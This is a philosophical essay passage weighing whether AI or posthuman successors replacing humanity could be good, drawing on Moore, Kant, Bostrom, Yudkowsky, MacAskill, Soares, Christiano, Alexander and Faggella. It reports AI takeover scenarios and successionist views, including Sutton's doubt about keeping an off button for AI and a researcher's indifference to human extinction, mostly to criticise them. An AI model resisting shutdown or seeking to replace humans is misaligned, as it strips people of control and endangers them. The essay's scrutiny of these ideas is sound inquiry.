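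The Empire shows that grandeur does not make a future good. Grandeur might still give us some reason to prefer one future to another, and the fairest test is to compare futures with equal well-being. A reef could have as many inhabitants as Sandberg's trillion Cotswold villages, all just as happy as the villagers, but living in a million different kinds of society. Nobody would be worse off in the reef, and it would contain far more to discover and admire. Many people would choose it, and they would not be confused. People respond similarly to Knutzen's example of the unified theory of physics, which concerns achievement.

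Scale does less well in this test. Suppose one future has ten billion people, each with a welfare of 50, and another has 500 billion, each with a welfare of 1. Total welfare is the same and the second civilisation is fifty times larger, but its size hardly seems to count in its favour. Duration gives a mixed result. Spreading the same lives over a million years instead of a thousand would leave more time for discoveries, but if nothing new ever happened, the extra centuries would seem to add little.

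So variety and achievement seem to give reasons of their own, while scale and duration matter mainly for what they make possible. Aesthetic value can compete with other benefits, but it does not entitle anyone to seriously harm a person who has not agreed to it. A city may build an opera house while some of its residents are poor, and even people who think the money badly spent would not usually call the city wicked. But if the opera could go on only while one resident stayed locked in a cell, almost nobody would think the music justified it. This limit matters for Sandberg's eels, and more so for humans whom someone proposes to replace.

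Sandberg uses grandeur for a more modest purpose. He told 80,000 Hours that if the future could be very grand, we have a very good reason to save it. This is a sound reason to avoid an empty world, provided that the future would also be good, but it doesn't support the claim that humans should be missing from that future.

Variety has the best claim to matter for its own sake, and it counts in favour of keeping humans. A reef with humans in it has one more kind of mind, and it has all of our languages and music as living traditions. The ten million people of the Towns would add only a millionth to its population. Keeping them would leave the other parts of grandeur almost unaffected, except perhaps the shape of the story. A reader with Lewis's taste in endings might find the story more moving if humans died out just as their children came into their own. The humans could fairly reply that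 they have no duty to die out for the sake of a better story.

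## Whether value and grandeur need someone to experience them

The people of the Empire, the Towns and the Reef all had lives that went well or badly for them, but a posthuman civilisation might contain no such lives. Its machines could prove theorems, rearrange stars and put up beautiful buildings without being conscious, that is, without feeling, seeing or enjoying anything. Whether such a future could be good depends on whether anything has final value when nobody experiences it. Philosophers were debating that question long before anyone proposed machines as successors to humanity.

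### Moore's two worlds

Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing is good except in relation to some consciousness or feeling. He wrote that although we call scenery good because it is beautiful, nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He accepted that a person may devote a lifetime to art or knowledge without thinking about who will benefit, but on reflection he held that these are worth pursuing only so far as they lead to happiness or to the excellence of human existence. He excluded "the existence of beings above the human" as a practical aim, partly because science could not yet discuss our influence on other intelligences. A transhumanist can fairly ask to reconsider that exclusion.

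In the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore quotes Sidgwick's passage to attack it. He asks readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest world they can conceive, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in or seen either world, or ever could. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. He admits that we will hardly ever face such a choice, that in practice the effects on conscious beings come first, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people there to enjoy it.

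Moore's experiment is hard to carry out on his terms, because anyone who pictures a sunset pictures it from somewhere and so puts a spectator back into the world. Moore also fills the ugly world with whatever is most disgusting "to us", which invites us to judge it by how it would smell. Even a reader who leaves all spectators out may have only a weak preference for the beautiful world. They might happily press a button to create it instead of the ugly one, but refuse if pressing the button gave them a week of toothache.

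Moore soon weakened this claim. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) traces how his view changed after that. By 1912 he thought nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

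Moore kept a role for beauty through his principle of organic unities, which holds that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains this with a sum. Admiring contemplation has a moderate value *a* on its own, and existing beauty has a value *b* that is tiny or zero. When someone admires beauty that really exists, the combination has a further value *c*, so the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. If an unconscious civilisation filled a galaxy with masterpieces, it would produce only *b*, because *a* and *c* both require someone to admire them.

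The philosopher Timothy Sprigge (2000) is more radical than Sidgwick. He defends the idealist principle that to be is to be experienced, so whatever exists is either an experience or part of one. If he is right, Moore's unseen worlds could not exist, and neither could a galaxy of machines that nobody experienced. But the principle also implies that every rock on the far side of the Moon is part of some experience, which is harder to believe than anything Moore asks us to accept.

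### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, devised a thought experiment that favours Moore's first view. The last man to survive the collapse of the world sets about destroying every living thing he can, animal or plant, "painlessly if you like". There is no other person left for him to harm, but Routley thought he still acts wrongly. On Routley's account, Western ethics lets people do as they wish if they harm neither others nor (irreparably) themselves, and he concluded that it was missing something. *The Modal Last Man* (2011) recounts his explanation that a thing can have value without any actual valuer.

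Readers could reach the same verdict for other reasons, because of two features of the case. The man kills animals, and an animal that could have gone on enjoying its life loses something even if it dies painlessly. He also seems to act just to destroy things, so we may be condemning his character. A version in which he only cuts down trees removes the first problem. Routley dealt with the second by imagining a large population of last people, made infertile by radiation, who kill off the wild animals and turn the forests into quarries and plantations for respectable reasons, such as keeping everyone employed. He thought they too behaved badly, but this version again involves killing animals. The cleanest test would combine the two changes, so that the last person alive, on a planet without animals, fells the last wood to keep warm. Far fewer readers are likely to object to that.

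Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, applied the idea to works of art. He suggested that if every person were doomed to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding pieces perished with them. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Another early critic, Don Mannison, asked what anyone could say to people who don't share it, since a survey would show only how people tend to answer, not which answer is right. Mannison himself held that a world without valuers contains no values.

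Routley once tentatively suggested that we should count harm to people who would suffer from an action "were they placed in the environment". On this approach, the value of an empty forest depends on possible people rather than actual ones. An unconscious civilisation's art would also count as valuable, because somebody would love it if they were there. But the approach seems to make almost anything valuable, even a heap of paperclips, since a possible creature that loved paperclips would delight in it.

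Even if Routley is right, his case helps the defenders of mindless successors less than it might seem to, because it concerns the destruction of things that already exist. It gives the last humans a reason to leave the forests standing, but no obvious reason to build a civilisation of unfeeling machines, especially not one that would clear the forests to make room for itself.

### Kant's wasteland

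Routley's last man leaves behind a worse world than he needed to, but Immanuel Kant would have said that the world after him was a wasteland in any case. In *Kant's Critique of Judgement*, an English translation of his 1790 work, he holds that without human beings all of creation would exist in vain, with no final purpose. He means a purpose that needs no further purpose to justify it. Grass may exist for cattle and cattle for people, but the chain has to end in something that doesn't exist for the sake of anything else.

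Kant argues that the chain of purposes in nature ends in human beings as moral agents, who can set their own purposes under a law that does not depend on nature. It does not end in human happiness, because plague, hunger and frost afflict us as much as other animals, and a person who makes happiness his whole purpose cannot regard his own existence as a final purpose. On this view, an empty world lacks someone to act well, and adding a contented spectator would not be enough.

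Kant applies the point to "every rational creature in the World", so his wasteland argument does not favor *Homo sapiens* in particular. On his view, posthumans who governed themselves by moral principles would save creation from being in vain, but a galaxy of blissful creatures with no power to choose would not, however high its total welfare. It is less clear what he should say about a machine that reasoned impeccably about its duties but felt nothing. The machine might count as a moral agent if moral agency consists in what a being can do, though many people would reply that a thing with no experiences cannot take responsibility for anything.

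The argument also makes a large assumption, that an intelligent cause designed the things in nature. Kant says we can ask what these things are for if we think of such a cause, but not if nature is only a mechanism. Readers who don't believe in a designer can still agree that moral agents have a special value, but for them nature has no chain of purposes that would be incomplete without moral agents.

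### An economy with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how a thriving civilisation might lose consciousness without a catastrophe. In his scenario, uploads can copy themselves, and researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts finds it cheaper to buy time on a specialist arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to run its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so the market favours standardisation. Uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors gradually displace them.

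This process may produce structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, without any of them being conscious. Bostrom calls this outcome "an uninhabited society", and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he compared it to a Disneyland without children. We already assume that companies, though complex and capable, feel nothing beyond what the people in them feel, and we close them down without remorse once they serve nobody.

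He does not predict that this will happen. The best arrangement might turn out to be bundles of abilities roughly the size of a human mind, in which case something like us would survive. The processes that plan and learn might also produce consciousness as they work, so that competition could not remove the experience and keep the ability. But he argues that competition does not protect consciousness for its own sake, so an unconscious process that does the same work more efficiently will replace a conscious one.

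In a companion scenario, the workers of the future are conscious but lack most of what makes consciousness worth having. They spend their lives on repetitive drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

This worry comes from within transhumanism. Bostrom holds that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he would mourn an uninhabited society because its machines were unconscious, not because they were machines. He also thinks it would not be enough for a small group of conscious beings to survive, since the unconscious machines would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. His remedy is a single world order, with no outside competitors, that could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind we value. Unconscious machines could then be useful, provided that they increased the resources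 available to conscious beings.

### Awe with nobody to feel it

A civilisation without conscious members might still look superb to a distant observer. It could be as large and long-lived as any in Sandberg's calculations, because size and lifespan do not depend on anyone's awareness. Grandeur may not depend on it either. Something can deserve awe even if nobody feels it, just as the canyons of Mars were deep before a spacecraft first photographed them.

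It is more doubtful that an uninhabited society could achieve anything. We don't credit a river with an achievement when it cuts a canyon, because it wasn't trying to do anything and nothing was hard for it. An unconscious machine that completed physics would fall somewhere between the river and Newton, since it would pursue a goal and overcome obstacles without ever wanting to know the answer. The society's rise and fall would also be closer to the life cycle of a star than to a tragedy, because nobody would hope or despair. Such a society could therefore be grand in the way a mountain range is, but perhaps not in any other way.

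### How could anyone tell?

A cautious person would want to know whether artificial minds were conscious before handing the future to them, and their success in achieving their goals would not show that they were. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a machine built to make paperclips achieves its goal whenever it makes one, but few people would call a universe of paperclips wonderful for that reason. The post also imagines an electrical switch with two positions, labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Nobody thinks that flipping it to "pleasure" does any good. On this view, some posthuman futures could be neither good nor bad, a possibility that people who argue about utopias and nightmares tend to overlook.

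The post's solution is to value experiences only so far as they resemble human ones. As one reply argues, this is too strict. A species without humour or love that applied the same rule would dismiss our jokes and friendships, and would overlook something valuable. The reply suggests looking instead at what a creature seeks and what happens inside it. For example, we infer that stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain is pleasant for the rat from the fact that it works to get more, and that similar brain activity accompanies pleasure in us.

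Behavior is weak evidence of consciousness in machines, which can seek things because their designers told them to and talk about feelings because they learned from human writing. The remaining evidence is how they work internally. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, proposes listing features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important and checking which of them a system has. The more it has, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious.

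The method can't be more reliable than the theories behind it, and those theories disagree. Global workspace theory links consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain, which a computer might imitate. Integrated information theory links it to the physical causal structure of a system, and its leading proponents deny that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious, whatever program it ran. The Cogitate Consortium tested the two theories against each other on 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), and the results went against important predictions of both. Such evidence can make it more or less probable that a mind very unlike ours is conscious, but it can't yet bring anyone close to certainty.

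### How sure would we need to be?

In the example of two futures, replacement has an expected value of 60*p* per life, where *p* is the chance that the successors are conscious, against 50 for the human future. Replacement is therefore better only if *p* exceeds 50/60, or about 83 per cent, so a chance of more than one in six that the successors' lives are worth nothing is enough to favour the human future. The harm to living people during the changeover raises the 83 per cent threshold by only 0.005 of a percentage point.

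The threshold falls if the successors would be happier.

| Successors' average welfare if they are conscious | Chance of consciousness above which replacement has the higher expected value |
|---|---|
| 60 | 83% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

The last row is troubling because it implies that we should give up the human future for a 99 per cent chance of nothing, as long as someone promises enough bliss in the remaining case. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that we should simply maximise expected welfare when the stakes are this high. The promise of a welfare of 5,000 would also be very hard to check.

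The successors might also be conscious and miserable. If there is a 5 per cent chance that their average welfare is minus 60, replacement is better only if the chance that they are happy exceeds 88 per cent. If the chance of misery is above one in twelve, replacement cannot be better on these figures, even if all the remaining probability goes to happiness.

Testing the first generation would not be enough either, because successors who began conscious could later give up consciousness under the pressures Bostrom describes. In the example, their future would contain more welfare than ours only if they stayed conscious for more than 8,333 of the 10,000 centuries, which no initial test of the machines could establish.

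The case for spending a century on research before replacing humans still holds when the chance that their successors would be conscious is above the threshold. If that chance were 90 per cent, replacing humans immediately would have an expected total of 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units. Replacing them only if research first showed that their successors would be conscious would raise the expected total to about 5.9 × 10¹⁵.

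In these sums, as in Sidgwick's view, beauty and knowledge that nobody experiences have no value. If they had some value, the threshold would fall only if successors, conscious or not, would produce more unperceived value than humans would. The human future would also contain mountains, music and physics, and whatever both futures contain cancels out. If the successors' surplus were worth 6 units for every life, the threshold would drop from 83 to 73 per cent. If it were worth a hundredth of that, which is closer to what Moore meant by "negligible", the threshold would drop by a tenth of a percentage point. Replacement by unconscious machines would have the higher value only if their surplus were worth more than 50 units per life, which is the value of all the welfare that humans would have enjoyed.

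### Art among the successors

Conscious successors could realise the larger value that Moore found in appreciating beauty, but consciousness alone would not be enough. In *The Ideal* he argues that appreciation requires both perceiving a thing's beautiful qualities and feeling an emotion that suits them. Someone who heard every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and was moved, but noticed none of the melodic or harmonic relations between the notes, would not appreciate its beauty, and neither would someone who grasped all those relations but felt nothing. Machines seem more likely to fail in the second way, since they might analyse a score better than any musician without being moved by it.

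In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, the artist and writer Kanad Chakrabarti asks whether a "Good Successor", a superintelligence that would be an acceptable heir to humanity, would bother with art, and lists reasons to doubt it. Humans may have developed art partly to attract mates, pass on culture to the young and bond with one another. A superintelligence would probably not reproduce sexually or have a long childhood. If it were the only one of its kind, it would have nobody to address. If there were several, they might read each other's source code and so have little use for a medium that appeals partly because it is ambiguous.

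Chakrabarti also suggests reasons they might make art anyway. They might recreate the civilisation that built them, much as people visit museums or honour their ancestors. They might leave works for aliens they expected to meet one day. Or they might have something like a drive for pleasure and create things "just because".

The last possibility matters most, because the others could all occur without enjoyment. An unfeeling machine could simulate ancient Athens to gather information, or build a monument to impress a rival. Bostrom notes that animals and people advertise their fitness with displays that consume resources, and that future minds might do the same, though he suspects that auditors could verify their claims with fewer resources. Even if the displays continued, they might not be worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival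 chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Successors who competed in this way might destroy a planet to impress one another, and the display would be worth less than a nightingale's song.

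## What successors would have to inherit from humans

Conscious successors could still live in ways we would find worthless, so anyone deciding whether to welcome them would also want to know what they cared about. Writers disagree about how much successors would need to share with us for their future to be worth having. The table lists five answers, from most to least demanding.

| What successors must have | A future that would qualify | A future that would not |
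|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole set of human values | Strange minds whose values grew out of ours | Minds with every human value except boredom |
| A few traits, such as curiosity and separate selves | Robots whose art we could not follow | A single mind that cares only about its task |
| Consciousness, and the power to extend it | Blissful minds throughout the galaxy | Unconscious machines throughout the galaxy |
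| Descent from us | Whatever our machines and their offspring choose to do | The same machines, if aliens had built them |
| Success in growing | Whatever captures the most energy | A happy town that stays small |

A good future without humans will take deliberate and very precise work if successors must inherit nearly all our values, but it may come about without anyone trying if they only need to grow.

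### A mind that never gets bored

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, gives the most demanding answer in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. They must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards we use to revise our morals.

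Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us, enjoy pleasures he can't understand and trade in goods he can't imagine. But he thinks such a galaxy would be an achievement, and that we will almost certainly get something dull instead if our successors don't inherit human values.

His main example is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

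A very intelligent mind might mostly repeat its favourite experience because of a trade-off between exploring (trying new things) and exploiting (repeating the best thing found so far). Suppose a mind has 1,000 evenings to fill with music. Each new piece is equally likely to give it any amount of enjoyment from 0 to 100, and an old piece gives it exactly as much as it did the first time. If the mind must decide in advance how many pieces to try, it does best to try about 44 and play its favourite on the other 956 evenings. With a million evenings, it should try about 1,400 pieces, which take up about one evening in 700. The share of evenings given to new pieces shrinks as the mind's future gets longer.

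People tire of their favourite music, so they keep looking for new music. Yudkowsky thinks evolution happened to give us this taste for novelty for its own sake, and that most possible minds would explore only as much as was efficient.

Successors may acquire something like boredom without anyone designing it in, because almost any goal requires exploration. A mind that has to do science, build spacecraft and outwit rivals must keep trying new things, but only while there is something useful to learn. The music lover in the example also explores, and stops when searching no longer helps. Competition could keep successors searching for much longer, because rivals would keep changing the problem. But the successors would then be looking for new ways to win, which may have little to do with new music or new kinds of friendship.

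Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery, found a perfect lover and helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has. It feels constant novelty while nothing new happens to it. He also considers the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, which is close to Bostrom's uninhabited society.

Whether the endlessly repeated experience is worthless depends on what we think has value. For someone who accepts the total view and thinks only pleasure counts, a superb experience is as good the billionth time as the first, and the mind without boredom may have found the best possible future. To agree with Yudkowsky, we have to think repetition adds little, as Sandberg does about his trillion Cotswold villages. Many people do think this, but the example relies on that judgment and so can't support it.

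Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* also gives a less demanding answer. It puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities, though he calls attempting such a list a fool's errand. He thinks that losing any one of the three would lose most of the expected value of the future, but that if an alien species had evolved just these few qualities, we might want to be friends with it. Such aliens would have inherited nothing from us, so a worthwhile future does not strictly require inheritance. The case for insisting on it must be that minds we design are unlikely to get the right values any other way.

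### How narrow is the target?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how many of the futures open to us would be nearly as good as the best we could achieve. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They measure value by gambles, so a future falls short of half if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They define extinction as humans dying out with no morally valuable successor taking their place, so good successors could in principle bring about a mostly great future.

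MacAskill and Moorhouse test this standard on what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They argue that even this world could miss most of the available value. On the total view it is far too small, since a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more. Other worlds that seem just as pleasant could fail in other ways. People might fill the future with machines that feel bliss but have no friends and know nothing, which would be a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter. If only experience matters, they might make the opposite mistake and support rich, striving lives with resources that could have produced far more bliss. They might also create vast numbers of identical lives when variety was important.

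MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. In a simple model, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. The best future in a thousand scores only 0.48, and about one future in 65 is worth at least half that.

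How we would judge successors depends heavily on whether we add or multiply the factors. Suppose one civilisation scores 0.95 on four factors but only 0.05 on the fifth, variety, while another scores 0.8 on all five. Their averages are close, at 0.77 and 0.80, but their products are 0.04 and 0.33, which makes the second civilisation worth about eight times as much. Losing one value can therefore ruin an otherwise excellent future if the factors multiply, whereas it lowers the average by at most 0.2 if they add.

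Some values seem to multiply, so that losing one would leave the future worthless however good everything else was. Consciousness seems to be one of these, because there can be no happiness without it. Losing music seems less serious, since a world of kind, curious and happy people who had never thought of singing would be poorer than ours in one respect but hardly worthless. Yudkowsky says that only some single losses would destroy all value, so his argument works only if successors are likely to lose one of those values.

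Yudkowsky fears a future with almost no value. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a higher standard, since a future that fails to be what they call mostly great may still be wonderful by any ordinary measure. Their argument also applies to humans. They note that since the invention of agriculture most people have lived in societies with grave moral faults, such as slavery and the subjection of women, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. They think a human civilisation would probably also fail to reach a mostly great future unless it deliberately aimed for one. The difficulty of reaching such a future therefore counts against replacing humans only if successors would be worse than we are at working out what it requires, or less interested in trying.

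### Cosmopolitan values

Many people find Yudkowsky's view parochial. They ask why the future should have human values rather than someone else's, and what is so special about the things humans happen to like.

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares distinguishes narrow tastes, such as his preference for vanilla ice cream, from broad wishes, such as the wish that everyone have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds get whatever satisfies them. He doesn't care whether AIs like vanilla. He would consider it a win if the future were full of weird artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand.

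But the broad wishes are human values too. Soares writes that the dream of a universe in which every kind of mind flourishes is "written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". We may hope that an ant queen gets what she wants, but this does not make her hope the same for us. Someone who says that successors should be free to pursue their own values, whatever those are, is therefore expressing a generosity the successors may lack.

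Yudkowsky adds that people who try to be broad-minded about the future seldom imagine anything bad enough to test their tolerance. They picture fascinating aliens rather than a galaxy of paperclips. When they reject the paperclips, they show that they already had standards for what makes a future good.

Soares's literal claim, that AIs won't acquire inclusive values automatically, is hard to dispute. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts it, but in the discussion below the post he objects to the suggestion that such values must be extremely rare. He focuses on a slight concern for what weaker creatures want. Humans have a little of this concern, and they are the only advanced minds we have observed. Listing the accidents that made humans kind may lower our estimate of the chance that AIs will be kind, but Christiano doesn't think it can bring that estimate close to zero. A machine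 that cared even slightly might leave us a tiny share of the universe's resources. Even so, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

Soares answers that one can care about a creature without giving it what it wants. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same money could help them grow into beings who understood friendship. A machine that cared for us in this way might improve us into something we would hate to become. Christiano replies that most people would try something else if the creatures they were helping disliked the help. This is a fair description of ordinary kindness, but we don't know whether a machine's kindness would include the same willingness to listen.

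Another commenter hates factory farming and would spend much of their money to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. People can evidently wish individual animals well without caring whether the species continues, and successors might feel the same about us.

Christiano and Soares are mainly arguing about whether humans would survive, but concern for the weak would also affect how successors treated one another. The rulers of the Empire in the earlier example would not have kept nine-tenths of its people as slaves if they had given much weight to what the slaves wanted. One suggestion in the same discussion is that humans became considerate because they evolved among others whose help they needed, and that AIs trained together might become considerate for the same reason. This might work, but humans who evolved under those conditions also learned to be cruel to outsiders.

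### Alexander's conditions

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks for much less than a full inheritance in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He begins with a quarrel at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander says he could take either side, depending on what the digital life is like.

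Alexander tells two stories to show this. In the hopeful one, humans and AIs live together in peace for a while, and some merge into cyborgs. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, while most humans stay on Earth or die out. The settlers remember us fondly. They have political squabbles, monuments to great robots of the past, and art that would baffle us as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. In the other story, an unconscious machine kills everyone, erases all record of us and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, and names several features that would make him more willing to accept it.

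One writer thinks humanity's successors should be conscious and would prefer them to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a single AI model already run at once, but he isn't sure whether a large group of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also wants successors to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics, but music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, and optimizing a mind solely for one task might remove it.

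Alexander does not expect us to pass on these traits by merging with our machines, though that would be the simplest way, since our successors would then partly be us. He points out that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but that this would be a terrible idea. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring so much of your brain that it would be unclear in what sense it was still yours. He also thinks the human part would soon be a burden. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

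Individuality is the least obvious item on Alexander's list. A single enormous mind could be happy, curious and inventive, and he doesn't explain in detail why it would be a worse successor than a population. Part of the reason may be that some of the things we value most, such as love, friendship and justice, require at least two people.

Alexander's remaining condition is that the successors should not take over by force. He imagines a more advanced alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens presumably have hopes and dreams, yet he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. Alexander thinks that if they plan to kill us, they are not as superior as they suppose. Their plan is a good reason to resist them and a sign of something alarming in their values, but it doesn't show that their later history would be worthless. Many people alive today descend from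 conquerors who did terrible things, and that doesn't make their lives less worth living.

### Machines as our children

The economist Robin Hanson regards advanced AIs as descendants of humanity. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he seems to think that any descendants of ours who spread to the stars will do complex and valuable things. This view requires them to have come from us but does not specify which of our values they should keep.

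In the same discussion, Christiano sets out what he takes to be the reasoning of Hanson and of Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher. On this view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and it would be better from our point of view if humans got their way. But we shouldn't do whatever it takes to ensure that. In particular, we shouldn't build a society in which AIs serve humans forever, because we wouldn't want to be treated like that if our positions were reversed. We have also benefited from changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent, and a galaxy of paperclips is a wildly unrealistic example of what AIs would create.

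The argument about slavery is a good reason not to make minds we would have to enslave. It is a weaker reason to let them replace us, since we could also avoid the problem by not making them.

The comparison with our ancestors is less persuasive. Religious freedom would have horrified a medieval bishop, and most of us think he would have been wrong. But every generation tends to approve of the changes that produced it, so our approval is weak evidence that change is usually for the better. All those changes also took place in human brains. The bishop got bored, loved his friends and enjoyed music, just as people who reject his views do today. History shows that values can change a good deal among minds built like ours without the future becoming worthless, but it gives little evidence about what happens when minds are built differently.

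Sutton, who received computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, in 2025, compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

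Few of his opponents think there is. Yudkowsky would welcome beings with no DNA at all if they had the right values. The comparison with children is more important, because it seems to show that we can give up control of our successors without knowing what they will value. But parents can do this partly because children are born with much already in place. Nobody has to teach a baby to mind being hurt or to tire of a toy, and most children come to want friends. An AI has only what its makers and its training give it, so the comparison assumes the inheritance that Yudkowsky says we can't take for granted. Parents who respect a grown child's independence would also still try to stop that child from committing a murder.

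### The worthy successor

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and entrepreneur, argues that the purpose of developing advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". He means an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes the symposium.

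Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create bliss and forms of moral value that we could never dream of. On this account, a worthy successor must be conscious and must extend both the reach of consciousness and the range of what conscious beings can experience. Elsewhere he calls what we should pass on "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes this to mean something like the spark of life, and reads Faggella as saying that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

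Conscious experiences differ from one another in ways that a flame passed from torch to torch does not. A mind that replays a single moment forever is conscious, and so is a prisoner under torture. Faggella's mention of bliss and moral value rules out the torture, but the mind replaying one moment could still count as a success, especially if it spreads to a great many stars. He could exclude it by insisting on new forms of value, but he would then have to explain what makes a new form valuable as well as new.

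The guests Samuel spoke to disagreed about how much of humanity should survive. A biologist told her that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because AIs had learned from human writing.

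His remark is a claim about inheritance, and it has some force. A system trained on our novels, letters and arguments has had far more exposure to human values than the imaginary machines Yudkowsky was writing about in 2009. But a mind can understand a value without sharing it. A historian may explain a fanatic's beliefs better than the fanatic could and still find them repellent. Training on human writing can teach a machine what boredom and sympathy are, which makes it easier to describe what we want it to care about but doesn't guarantee that it will care.

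Samuel writes that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. She calls the view highly influential. Not every guest shared it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed with him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Futurism quotes, says that only a small number of people want humans to get out of AI's way but that they hold positions of great influence.

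Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label obscures a larger group. Many influential technologists reject AI successionism but still expect posthumans to take over from our species, and want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. They want successors to inherit much more from humans than Faggella asks for, since a posthuman who began as a human would probably keep some memories, habits and loves. The two groups' plans would therefore lead to very different futures, and anyone who cares what successors value has a reason to distinguish them.

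People in the industry also discuss handing control to an AI while humans go on living. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. A ruler and an heir would need different things from us. A benevolent ruler would have to care about humans and understand us in detail, but it could rule without feeling anything. An heir in a world without humans would not need to know how to look after us, but its own life would have to be worth living.

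### Maximising one thing

Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, requires successors to inherit the least from humans. Verdon has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, and that one of the movement's goals is to advance this process. By that standard, successors would need to inherit only the progress humans have already made toward that goal.

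The fact that the universe tends to produce something doesn't show that it is good. Weeds and viruses spread very well, and nobody thinks that gives us a duty to help them.

Another problem with maximizing a single scientific quantity is that it can rank worthless things above valuable ones. Some people propose maximizing complexity, because brains and societies are complex. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing. A very short program can print the letter A a hundred thousand times. *Hamlet* needs a longer one, though patterns in English allow some compression. A random string of letters as long as *Hamlet* usually needs the longest program of the three, because it has no pattern to exploit, so maximizing Kolmogorov complexity would favor a galaxy of random noise over a galaxy of libraries.

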